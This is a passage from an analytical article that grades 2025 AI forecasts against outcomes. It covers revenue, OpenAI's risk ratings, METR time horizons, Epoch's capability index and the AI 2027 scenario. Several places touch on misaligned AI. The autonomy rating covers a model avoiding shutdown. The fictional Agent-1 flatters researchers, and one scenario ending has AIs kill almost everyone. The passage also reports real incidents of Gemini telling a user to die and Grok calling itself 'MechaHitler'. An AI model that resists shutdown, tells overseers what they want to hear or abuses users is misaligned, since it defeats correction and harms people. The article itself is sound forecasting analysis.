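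But Lifland's argument covers only people who multiplied the $4.7 billion. The same page also gave OpenAI's $11.6 billion projection, which was for yearly revenue. Someone who started from that figure and added a few billion for Anthropic and xAI would have mixed the two measures and landed near $16 billion. None of the published material shows how many people did this. Confusion probably lowered some forecasts, but it is hard to believe that it explains most of the miss, since multiplying the $4.7 billion gives the same number.

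### Revenue as a measure of usefulness

The $30.4 billion total also combines revenue counted in different ways. When a customer buys access to a model through a cloud provider, OpenAI counts only its own share of the payment, while Anthropic counts the full price. You and Bye point out that this inflates Anthropic's revenue relative to OpenAI's. The two companies' figures are therefore less comparable than they look, but only a very large correction would bring the total down to $16 billion.

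Revenue is one of the few measures of whether people find AI useful enough to pay for. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had suggested that models were becoming more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predicted, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predicted. Epoch thinks the survey largely supports him, except that revenue grew faster than even the survey's rather bullish respondents expected.

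That exception is serious, but revenue can grow without better models. More people may hear about a product, or a company may get enough chips to serve customers it previously had to limit. You and Bye think that better models and wider adoption both played a large part. Friar emphasises chips, arguing that more computing power would have brought in more customers sooner. OpenAI's computing capacity went from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025, while annualized revenue went from $2 billion to $6 billion to more than $20 billion. If she is right, planned capacity would have been a useful leading indicator of revenue. Three yearly figures aren't enough to establish this, however, because a company that expects more customers will also buy more chips, and Friar was making a case for large spending on computing.

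### OpenAI's risk levels

The next four questions were about dangerous capabilities, as measured by OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's system for tracking severe risks from its models. The framework, first published in 2023, had four risk categories, each rated Low, Medium, High or Critical. Respondents gave the probability that OpenAI would report a higher level by the end of 2025 than it had reported for o1-preview. Only the level before safeguards counted.

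| Category | Change needed for a Yes | Median probability | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to Medium | 60% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium to High | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to High | 40% | None |
| Model autonomy | Low to Medium | 65% | Yes |

The published accounts disagree about two of o1-preview's starting levels. In their May 2025 update, Binksmith and colleagues wrote that it had been Low on weapons and Medium on cybersecurity, while Epoch's table lists it as Medium on weapons and Low on cybersecurity. Epoch must be right about cybersecurity, because the organisers had asked whether any model would reach "Medium or higher" in that category, which would have been pointless if o1-preview was already there. They asked about High for weapons, which makes sense as the next step up from Medium. The update probably swapped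 the two levels.

The questions on cybersecurity and autonomy resolved early. Deep Research, an OpenAI system that searches the web and writes reports, reached Medium on cybersecurity. The small reasoning model o3-mini reached Medium on autonomy, which here covers a model's ability to improve itself or avoid being shut down. Both categories depend heavily on programming and computer use, where the respondents expected fast progress.

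OpenAI dropped persuasion in April 2025, when it replaced its whole framework with one that tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In May, the organisers said they would be unable to resolve the weapons question either, but they later resolved it as Yes.

They had a reasonable case for changing their minds. The new biological and chemical category covers much of the old one, and Epoch judged that GPT-5.2 seemed to meet the old definition of High. But the question was about a rating reported by OpenAI, which had stopped giving ratings in the old category. A respondent who gave a low probability partly because OpenAI might change its categories could fairly argue that the question should have resolved No, or at least been left unresolved.

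This ruling on a discontinued scale makes a large difference to how accurate the forecasts look. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for Yes, 0 for No), so lower is better. On the cybersecurity and autonomy questions alone, the median forecasts average 0.14, a good score. Adding the weapons question raises the average to 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time.

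Dropping the affected questions would have biased the results in favor of people who gave high probabilities. These questions can resolve Yes in any month but can resolve No only at the end of the year. If the company changes the scale in April, dropping the questions that are still open leaves only those that have already resolved Yes. Resolving the weapons question by the nearest equivalent seems the better choice, provided that readers know about it.

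### Why respondents underestimated the weapons risk

A model could meet OpenAI's old definition of High either by helping an expert develop a new kind of threat or by giving somebody with basic training, such as an introductory biology course, meaningfully better help in creating a known one. Many respondents argued that models would struggle to come up with anything truly new, and Epoch thinks they were right. But Epoch believes GPT-5.2 met the second condition, which was enough on its own.

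As with Cybench, some respondents expected the company to avoid reporting a high result. That may have lowered the forecasts a little, but the same incentive applied to cybersecurity and autonomy, where the median was above 50%. The larger mistake seems to have been underestimating AI's capabilities in biology. According to Epoch, a separate study found that biology experts and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments) also drastically underestimated how much AI would help with biological work, so more expertise in either field would probably not have prevented the error.

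Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI wrote in its report on Deep Research that several tests indicated its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and that it expected them to cross the threshold in the near future. When it released o3 and o4-mini in April, it rated both below High. It said they could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat, but that the risk was limited because experts already know a good deal.

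OpenAI assigned all of these ratings to its own models. A company may rate a model cautiously before it has firm evidence, or wait longer than outsiders would like. Forecasters therefore had to predict OpenAI's decisions as well as AI progress, and the results can't separate the two.

### Public concern

Each month the polling company Gallup asks Americans what they think is the most important problem facing the country. People answer in their own words and can name more than one problem. The last question in the AI Digest survey was what share of answers Gallup would classify as "advancement of computers/technology". The share had averaged about 0.4% in late 2024. The median respondent expected it to be 2% by the end of 2025, and the actual share was about 0.6%.

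The miss was small in percentage points, but the forecast was more than three times the result. In April 2025, crime, education and race relations each stood at 2%, while abortion, terrorism and taxes each stood at 1%. So the median respondent expected technology to become as prominent a worry as crime within a year, which was quite a bold prediction.

The few people who forecast more than 5% expected AI to take jobs and worries about AI safety to spread. Epoch suspects that most of the others didn't think hard about the exact number and picked a round one, like 1% or 2%, to express a modest increase. That seems likely, since it takes some effort to see how much 1% and 2% differ on this scale. According to the AI Futures Project, three of its staff members, Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and Jonas Vollmer, did particularly well on this question compared with other respondents. They work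 on dramatic scenarios for AI but evidently didn't expect the public to notice soon.

The resolved figure of 0.6% is rather sensitive to small changes, because it represents six people in a poll of 1,000. It also depends on which months the organisers averaged. Cotra gives the December 2025 reading alone as 1%, which would reduce the miss from 1.4 points to one.

It also measures priority more than worry. Someone can be quite anxious about AI and still name inflation or immigration first, and an answer about "technology" may not be about AI. Cotra would have preferred to track where AI ranks among people's concerns, but she knew of no regular poll that did so. Another poll she cites, by David Shor, found that optimists about AI outnumbered pessimists by 4.4 percentage points, with 24% unsure.

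### Ajeya Cotra's results

Cotra came third in the survey. By her own account, her forecasts were too high on most benchmarks and somewhat too high on public concern, but fine on OpenAI's risk levels. She wrote that she had "completely bombed" on revenue.

She noticed that this was the opposite of the usual complaint, which is that AI forecasters underestimate test scores and overestimate how useful the models will be. She felt she had made the usual mistake in earlier years, but she couldn't check because she hadn't written down clear predictions.

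She was puzzled that her revenue forecast was so far off. According to the survey, the three companies' revenue had grown almost sevenfold in a year, but she had heard elsewhere that it was growing three- or fourfold. A friend who looked into it told her that the true figure for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. If she had applied the growth she expected to that figure, she would have forecast about $24 billion, which she would have considered only somewhat too low. Her actual forecast of $17 billion was still closer to the result than the forecasts of at least half the respondents.

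## Extending trend lines: task length, a combined capability index and computing power

Cotra's revenue forecast used a reasonable growth rate but the wrong starting figure. Anyone extending a trend has to choose both, as well as what to measure. Benchmark scores are awkward to extrapolate because they can't pass 100%, so their trend lines must eventually flatten. METR and Epoch AI have each built a measure without that ceiling, and both publish enough data for others to check how well the trend held in 2025.

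### How METR measures time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person needs to do the task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking out the shell script from a list of four files, takes a person three seconds. Writing a program to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30 takes eight hours.

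METR hired professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks against the clock. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, or a researcher's estimate if METR had no successful attempt to time. Each AI model then tries each task about eight times, and every attempt counts as a pass or a fail. The researchers fit a logistic curve to the results, which describes how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer:

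probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, and h and β are fitted separately for each model. When t equals h, the denominator is 2 and the probability of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β controls how quickly that probability falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues also estimated the task length at which the curve crosses 80%, which was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon.

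A one-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can work alone for an hour, because AI systems typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A model's chance of success also varies among one-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

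The people METR timed were also new to the tasks. On a small set of problems from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, and the models' results fitted the contractors' times better than the staff's. A 60-minute horizon might therefore correspond to only 3 to 12 minutes of work for somebody who already knows the project.

### Two doubling times, tested on 2025

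If the horizon doubles at regular intervals, the extrapolation is simple:

future horizon = starting horizon × 2^(elapsed time ÷ doubling time)

Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled every 207 days since 2019, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The models of 2024 alone gave 143 days. METR's original report had also raised the possibility of a doubling every three to five months, but on only six data points, as *METR time horizons now 10x/year* recalls. So forecasters in spring 2025 could choose between a slow trend with six years of data behind it and a fast one with very little. (The 207-day figure comes from a version of the paper that already included o3, so it is not quite a forecast made in February.)

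The test starts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out on 24 February 2025 and has a horizon of 60 minutes on METR's newer set of tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 came out 273 days later. A doubling time of 207 days gives 1.32 doublings over that period, which multiplies the horizon by 2.5 and predicts about 150 minutes for Opus 4.5. A doubling time of four months gives 2.24 doublings and predicts about 280 minutes.

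METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes on the original tasks and 320 minutes, with an interval of 170 to 729, on the January 2026 version, which has 228 tasks. The same calculation works for other models METR measured during the year. Figures below are in minutes, with predictions rounded to the nearest ten.

| Model and 2025 release date | 207-day doubling | Four-month doubling | Measured, original tasks | Measured, January 2026 tasks |
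|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, 16 April | 70 | 80 | 94 | 121 |
| GPT-5, 7 August | 100 | 150 | 138 | 214 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 19 November | 150 | 280 | 173 | no January figure |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November | 150 | 280 | 289 | 320 |

The faster trend was more accurate overall, and it predicted Opus 4.5 almost exactly. But GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released five days before Opus 4.5, was much closer to the slower, 207-day trend. If the test had ended with that model, the two trends would have looked about equally accurate, or the slower one perhaps slightly better.

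A likelihood ratio, the probability of an outcome under one view divided by its probability under a rival view, shows roughly how much the Opus 4.5 result should count. If METR's measurement error follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and the two predictions are treated as exact, the 320-minute result was about eight times as likely under the four-month trend as under the 207-day trend. On the original tasks, where the interval was very wide (110 to 1,268 minutes), the ratio is only about two. That is decent evidence for the faster trend, but someone who was initially confident in the slower one could reasonably have kept some confidence in it.

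This calculation leaves out the uncertainty in the starting value, which may matter less than it seems. If METR chooses easy tasks, every model's horizon goes up, so the errors partly cancel when one horizon is divided by another. Kwa and colleagues trust the slope of their trend more than any single model's horizon for this reason. But the errors can't cancel completely here, because Opus 4.5's estimate depends heavily on long tasks that provide little information about Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The January version has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. *How to game the METR plot* makes a similar criticism of the original tasks, only 14 of which fell in the one-to-four-hour range that contained the horizons of the best 2025 models.

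### METR's correction, and other doubts about the curve

In March 2026 METR fixed a mistake in how it fitted the curves. The old procedure penalised steep slopes, which made all the curves a little too flat. For strong models, a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the fix cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon on the original tasks as 56 minutes before the correction and about 55 in March 2026.

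A full 20% cut would lower Opus 4.5's figure from 320 minutes to 256, which is still closer to the faster trend's 280 than to the slower trend's 150. The implied doubling time would rise only from 113 days to about 130. The evidence would still favor the faster trend, but much less strongly, with the likelihood ratio falling from about eight to about three.

Other modelling choices matter at least as much. METR's analyst took Claude Opus 4.6, a later model that occasionally failed very easy tasks, and refitted its curve as if it had passed every task under 15 minutes. The model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only improved its results. The easy failures had made the curve shallower, and a shallower curve stays above 50% for longer. The analyst thinks the choice of tasks creates even more uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

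*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) drops the assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human needs to do it. In its results for 26 AIs, difficulty barely changes between 2 and 30 minutes and rises steadily at most other lengths. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

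This affects the choice of trend, because the best models crossed most of that flat stretch between GPT-4 and the end of 2024, and some of the apparent speed-up in 2024 may therefore come from the tasks. On the January 2026 version, horizons since the start of 2024 doubled every 89 days. Extending that rate from Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have given Opus 4.5 a horizon of about 510 minutes, which is far too high. The growth during 2025 took place on the harder stretch, so the flat stretch doesn't explain it.

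Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects to the contrived tasks and to the small, unrepresentative group of people METR timed. These are good reasons not to take "five hours" literally, but they matter less for the doubling time, which would be wrong only if the resulting bias changed with task length or from one model to the next. Kwa and colleagues looked for a difference of this kind and found that models scored worse on messier tasks, such as those in a changing environment, but improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy ones.

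One of the paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026), thought many people overstated the precision of the measurements. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* goes further and argues that the trend is visible over several years but not over shorter periods. Nine months is a short period, and the 2025 data can't distinguish a four-month doubling time from the 143-day one, which would have predicted about 225 minutes. The data do make a seven-month doubling time look too slow. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* recounts how a forecaster extended the 2019–2025 rate into 2026 and soon found it much too conservative.

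### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Time horizon depends on one organisation's set of tasks. Epoch AI's index combines results from dozens of benchmarks, which is difficult because no model has been tested on all of them. Early models were never tested on FrontierMath, and there is little to learn from giving a new model a test from 2020.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, solved this by estimating how capable the models are and how hard the benchmarks are at the same time. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows

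score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α describes how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If two models have never taken the same test, the method can still compare them through other models that took tests in common with each. The researchers fitted all the values at once to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out models with results on three or fewer.

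The scale is arbitrary, like a temperature scale. Epoch sets it by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations. The calculation doesn't use release dates or computing power, so it doesn't force scores to rise steadily over time.

A single number hides differences in what models do well. Claude Sonnet 4.5 does better on SWE-bench Verified than its overall capability would predict, and several Claude models do worse than predicted on a benchmark that involves images. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would also double its weight without good reason. Still, the index is closely related to time horizon. In a check on models they had held back from the fit, Ho and colleagues found that capability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons.

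### How much the index rose in 2025

Epoch's later edition of the index includes GPT-5.2 Pro, which OpenAI released in December 2025. This edition is the basis for an analysis of how long each model had held the lead, which Epoch announced in *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The best score rose by 12 points between o1 in December 2024 and GPT-5.2 Pro a year later. It rose by about 14.5 points a year if measured from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5.2 Pro.

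The two starting points are only three months apart, but the best score jumped by about six points between them. Starting from o1-mini includes that jump and adds very little time. Neither starting point is unfair. A calendar year is the natural choice for judging forecasts about 2025, but 2025 began just after the jump.

For comparison, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fitted two connected straight lines to the leading models' scores and found that the best fit put the bend in April 2024. The index rose by 8.3 points a year before then and 15.5 afterwards, with 90% intervals of 6 to 11 and 13 to 18. The gain of 12 points falls between the two intervals, while the rate of 14.5 falls within the later one. Depending on which figure is used, progress in 2025 was either slower than the recent trend or about on trend, but by either figure it was faster than before April 2024.

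The scores are also uncertain. In the edition Epoch used for this analysis, o1 scored 142.3 and Gemini 3 Pro, the leader at the end of 2025, scored 154.0. That is a gain of 11.7 points, but it could be as small as 8 or as large as 18 or 19 if the two scores lay at opposite ends of their intervals.

The bend comes oddly early, in April, five months before OpenAI previewed o1. This may be partly because the two lines have to meet. If reasoning models brought a sudden jump in late 2024, connected lines can't show it and can only approximate it by steepening earlier.

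### Predicting models the curve has not seen

A curve can fit past data well and still predict badly. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) therefore compared eight kinds of curve by how well they predicted later models' performance. It fitted each curve to the data up to some date, measured the curve's errors over the following six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. The candidates ranged from a single straight line to a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a finite date.

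The researchers ran this on four measures. The Epoch index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and a combined mathematics index all showed strong signs of acceleration. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, did best across these three. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. On WeirdML, a set of programming problems that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, a single straight line did best.

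Several accelerating curves did almost as well as the two lines, so Epoch's researchers couldn't settle on a precise growth rate. The two lines also rely on some hindsight, because in mid-2024 hardly anyone would have thought to draw a separate line for a kind of model that had not come out yet.

Ho and colleagues ran a test closer to a real forecaster's position. They extended the straight-line trend from the start of September 2024, which they chose as the worst possible moment because it was just before the first reasoning models. The line was slightly too low over the next year. That is a respectable result for such a crude method, given that every record-setting model in that period was a reasoning model.

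Apparent accelerations deserve more suspicion. When the same researchers tested their method for detecting accelerations on simulated data that contained none, it gave a false positive 38% of the time on average.

### Computing power as a leading indicator

All these methods extend past results. Some forecasters prefer to track what goes into a model, because companies order chips and build data centres long before anyone sees a score. They usually measure training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run.

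In 2025, computing power would have been a misleading guide to capability. Each earlier GPT generation used roughly 100 times as much as the one before, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 operations for pretraining to continue the pattern. Epoch AI estimates that it used about 6 × 10^25, with a range of 2 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. GPT-4.5 very likely used more than GPT-5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), yet GPT-5 scored almost 13 points higher on the Epoch index.

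According to Epoch, OpenAI put its effort into post-training, the stage after pretraining that includes reinforcement learning, and applied it to a smaller model. Reinforcement learning requires many attempts, which take less computing power with a smaller model. Josh You of Epoch also told Transformer he believed OpenAI had found its larger model, GPT-4.5, worse at coding than an Anthropic model already on sale.

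Pretraining still worked, however. The blogger tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, used Meta's eight Llama 3 models to estimate how benchmark scores rise with pretraining compute, and found that GPT-4.5 did about as well as its size predicted, or slightly better. Training compute therefore predicted GPT-4.5's performance fairly well but was a bad predictor of the year's best model, because companies had found cheaper ways to improve models than scaling up pretraining. It also predicts poorly across companies. Grok 4, which xAI released a month before GPT-5, scored 2.6 points lower than GPT-5, although Epoch estimates that it used about eight times as much training compute.

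The final training run also uses only a small part of a company's computing power. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's computing power in 2024 went on experiments. Total capacity gave a better signal of progress than the size of a single run. OpenAI's capacity roughly tripled in 2025, by its finance chief's figures, while the training compute of its flagship model fell. Spending similarly shows that a company can afford more experiments and longer training, but not which of them will work or when.

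Spending and capacity are probably more useful for forecasting several years ahead than one. Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025* describes a report on AI in 2030, for which Epoch's researchers extended the trends in computing power, electricity and data. They judged that companies could probably overcome the bottlenecks. That supports expecting continued progress, but it is little help in predicting a score for December 2025.

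Estimates of algorithmic efficiency, the rate at which better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability, are imprecise. Ho and colleagues assume that capability equals k × log(training compute) + b, where b stands for the quality of the methods. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, since models within each generation differed only in scale, and then measured how fast b had risen among the leading models. They estimate that the compute needed falls by a factor of six each year, with a range from 1 (no progress) to 50.

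Even a precise estimate wouldn't have helped much in advance, because the researchers can calculate b only once a model has scores. They can use b to explain a past gain, but a forecaster has to assume that it will keep rising at the same rate.

How companies divide their compute may be more informative, though outsiders rarely see the split. As long as reinforcement learning takes a small share, a company can increase its reinforcement learning compute tenfold without a much larger total budget. Once the share is large, that compute can grow only as fast as the budget. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* therefore predicts that growth in time horizons will probably slow in 2026 or 2027.

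### From release dates to benchmark scores

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (February 2025), Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues tried to turn a general trend into forecasts for particular benchmarks in January 2026.

The method first fits a straight line through the Elo ratings of the best models against release date. These ratings, a system borrowed from chess, come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the one they prefer. The method then fits an S-shaped curve that converts a rating into a benchmark score. Ratings have no ceiling, so they can keep rising in a straight line, while the curve makes the benchmark scores level off near 100%.

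The researchers compared six such methods on 38 existing models, each time fitting the method to older models and predicting the scores of newer ones. Predicting scores directly from release dates gave a typical error of 12.5 percentage points. Adding the Elo step reduced it to 9.5. Using a summary of each model's results on other benchmarks gave a slightly lower error, 8.2, but few of the latest models had all the necessary scores. Combining training compute with Elo gave the largest error, 19.7. The researchers acknowledge that some of these tests looked only two months ahead, so those tests were weak evidence of how well the methods would forecast almost a year ahead.

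The forecasts came in two versions because results depend heavily on the software around a model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the researchers' simple set-up and 62.2% with the best public one.

| Benchmark | Forecast, simple set-up | Forecast, best set-up | AI Digest survey median | Best score, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
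| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The forecasts for the best set-up are the right ones to compare with record scores, since companies want to show their models at their best. These forecasts were 6 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low on Cybench, a typical error of about 12 points. That error is slightly larger than in the tests on past models, which isn't surprising because the forecasts looked further ahead and covered different benchmarks.

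The formula's errors on both benchmarks were nearly the same as those of the survey's several hundred respondents, which suggests that the respondents' psychology was not the main cause. On SWE-bench Verified, the formula allowed a maximum score of 100%, with no allowance for faulty problems. On Cybench, few people had tried to get the most out of the models by early 2025, so the public scores probably understated what the models could do.

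The RE-Bench forecast was the clearest failure. The researchers had scores for only eight leading models, from tests in which METR had made little effort to improve the models' performance, and they warned that 0.73 might be too low. They expected a score of 1 around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Gemini 3 Pro passed 1 in 2025, though on only five of the seven problems. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 reached METR's human standard in 86% to 100% of its attempts at four RE-Bench problems, compared with between none and half for Opus 4.5.

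The formula did better at predicting when models would reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified. It gave March 2026, and Anthropic reported 93.9% in April. For Cybench it gave December 2026, but by April Claude Mythos Preview was solving every Cybench task Anthropic tried.

Pimpale and colleagues had said their forecasts might be too cautious, because they had fitted them almost entirely to models from before o1. A chat rating may also be a poor predictor of what newer models can do, because reinforcement learning on checkable problems can make a model much better at breaking into computers without making its answers more pleasant to read.

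## The AI 2027 scenario, graded against 2025

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is far more ambitious than Pimpale and colleagues' benchmark forecasts. Published in April 2025, it is a story about how AI might develop from the middle of that year to superhuman AI in 2027 and beyond. It covers 2025 and 2026 a few months at a time, and 2027 month by month. In one ending, the AI companies keep racing, and in 2030 their AIs kill almost everyone. In the other, the leading company slows down for a few months and people stay in control.

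Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the project. Eli Lifland wrote the first draft in early 2024, he said in *50*, an episode of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026). Thomas Larsen, an AI safety researcher, joined later in 2024. Romeo Dean, a Harvard student, forecast computing power and security, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging. The team ran about 25 tabletop exercises and got comments from more than 100 people.

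The AI 2027 team thought 2027 was the most likely single year for superhuman AI, but their median forecasts were later. *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander's announcement on Astral Codex Ten, suggested treating the scenario as roughly 80th percentile for speed, so the team probably expected somewhat slower progress. But their forecasts for 2025 looked at most nine months ahead, which should have made them easier to get right than the AI Digest survey's.

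### What happens in the story in 2025

In the AI 2027 scenario, companies in mid-2025 advertise AI agents as personal assistants that can order a burrito or add up a month's spending. These agents carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, but few people use them. Coding agents are more successful. They take instructions through workplace chat, make large changes to a program on their own and sometimes save a programmer days. Research agents spend half an hour searching the web to answer one question. All of these agents are unreliable, and the best cost hundreds of dollars a month, but many companies find a use for them.

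In the AI 2027 scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain stands in for whichever American firm is ahead. By late 2025, it is building the largest data centres in the world. Training its latest public model took 10^27 operations, about 50 times as many as GPT-4. It has finished training Agent-1, an internal model that is especially good at helping with AI research. Agent-1 is also good at hacking, could help terrorists design biological weapons, and tends to give researchers the answers they want to hear. OpenBrain's rivals are three to nine months behind.

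### The pace multiplier

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded these predictions in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026). For each numerical prediction, they estimated a pace multiplier, which is actual progress divided by the progress the scenario predicted, so a multiplier of 0.5 means progress was half as fast as predicted.

In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, from Claude Opus 4.1. Counted in percentage points, this gives

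pace = (74.5 − 72) / (85 − 72) = 2.5 / 13 ≈ 0.19

so about a fifth of the predicted gain happened.

Another way to measure pace is to divide the time the scenario took to reach a given level by the time it took in reality. In the scenario, the leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025, two to three months after publication. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, after six or seven months. The pace is therefore between about 0.3 and 0.5, depending on the exact days. The authors' figure was 0.44, so they probably used this method, at least for valuation. The two methods agree when a quantity rises in a straight line, but can differ a lot when growth speeds up or slows down.

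The 0.19 for SWE-bench Verified may be too low. The starting figure of 72% looks like o3's best-of-five score, while Opus 4.1 had only one attempt at each problem. In May 2025 Anthropic reported 80.2% for Claude Sonnet 4 when the system could make several attempts and choose between them. With that score, the pace would be 0.63. The forecast was still too high, because even the survey's year-end result was below 85%.

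### The results by category

| Prediction | In the scenario | In reality | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | 0.19 (in points) |
| Leading company's annualized revenue, end of 2025 | $18B | about $20B | slightly ahead |
| Leading company's valuation | $500B in June | $500B in October | 0.44 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | two published curves | one measured trend | 1.04 or 0.66 |
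| Speed-up of AI research by AI | higher starting level | lower starting level | 0.17 |
| Computing power | several predictions | largest training run uncertain | mostly on pace |

AI 2027's revenue forecast was very good, and much closer than the survey's. OpenAI's revenue finished the year 11% above the forecast, or about one month ahead at the rate it was growing.

The time horizon grade depends on which version of the forecast is used. AI 2027's original graph contained an error, and measured horizons grew at 0.66 times the pace of its curve. Its authors later compared the measurements with a typical run of their April 2025 model, chosen from the runs in which AI can take over all coding by March 2027. Measured horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of that curve.

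The 0.66 is the fairer grade for the forecast as published, because readers in April 2025 saw the faulty curve. The 1.04 is more relevant to whether the model's assumptions were reasonable, but it is weak evidence about 2027, because two models from the same team give very different forecasts. If progress keeps pace with AI 2027, the April 2025 model puts the 80% horizon at about three working weeks by the end of 2026, and the newer one puts it at about a year.

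The rest of the story depends most on how much AI speeds up AI research. AI 2027 measures this with a research multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that a company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would have made in a week and a half without AI. The scenario puts the multiplier at 1.5 in early 2026 and 1.9 by the end of that year. After METR's trial found that AI tools had slowed experienced programmers down, the authors lowered their estimate for early 2025. Their revised estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for the start of that year.

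Kokotajlo has argued that the grade of 0.17 is misleading, because the multiplier started lower than predicted but rose about as fast. This is a fair point about the rate, but a lower start still delays everything that depends on the multiplier. Also, nobody can observe the multiplier directly, so the comparison is between two educated guesses.

The AI 2027 team judged that computing power was mostly on pace, with the possible exception of the largest training run. Their best guess, about which they were very unsure, was that no company had trained a model with substantially more computing power than GPT-4.5, which came out before the scenario did. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations to train, roughly half of what OpenBrain's public model used in the story and an eighth of what Agent-1 used. Unlike OpenAI, OpenBrain improved its models mainly by training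 them on a much larger scale.

### Which average to use

The grading's main estimate is that progress ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Averaging the predictions within each category and then combining the categories gave between 58% and 66%, depending on the kind of average. If every prediction counts equally, the mean is 75% and the median is 84%.

The difference comes largely from computing power, the subject of 7 of the 15 predictions. Those seven make up 47% of the average when each prediction counts equally, but would make up 20% if each of the five categories counted equally.

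AI Futures Project prefers to average by category because its main uncertainty is how capable a model will be for a given amount of computing power, and other measures track capability more directly than compute. That seems right, given how poorly training compute predicted the year's best model. But an average over categories depends on the category boundaries, and the scenario didn't specify weights. Different averages can therefore support calling 2025 either "nearly on schedule" or "not much more than half speed".

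An outsider's review, *Checking in on AI-2027*, put progress about one month behind the scenario in early October 2025. That is five months of the scenario's progress in six months, or 0.83 times its pace, which is close to the median for individual predictions. The review came too early to cover most of the scenario's predictions for late 2025.

### The authors' grades for their own prose

Lifland and Kokotajlo also graded the story's descriptions and judged most of them on pace. They thought they had been right about personal assistants. They noted that OpenAI had advertised its ChatGPT agent by showing it booking a trip, and that few people used such agents. They also rated their description of coding agents highly, though these agents hadn't become especially popular in workplace chat and may have been a little more reliable than in the story.

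AI 2027 correctly described how companies train models, but its authors admitted that this was an easy prediction because it was already true in April 2025. The scenario was wrong about the race, in which the leading American company was at most about two months ahead of the next. It also predicted no more unprovoked incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as Google's Gemini telling a user to die. In July 2025, xAI's Grok called itself "MechaHitler", a possible counterexample. AI 2027's authors couldn't decide how much the incident counted, because users had prompted only some of Grok's behaviour.

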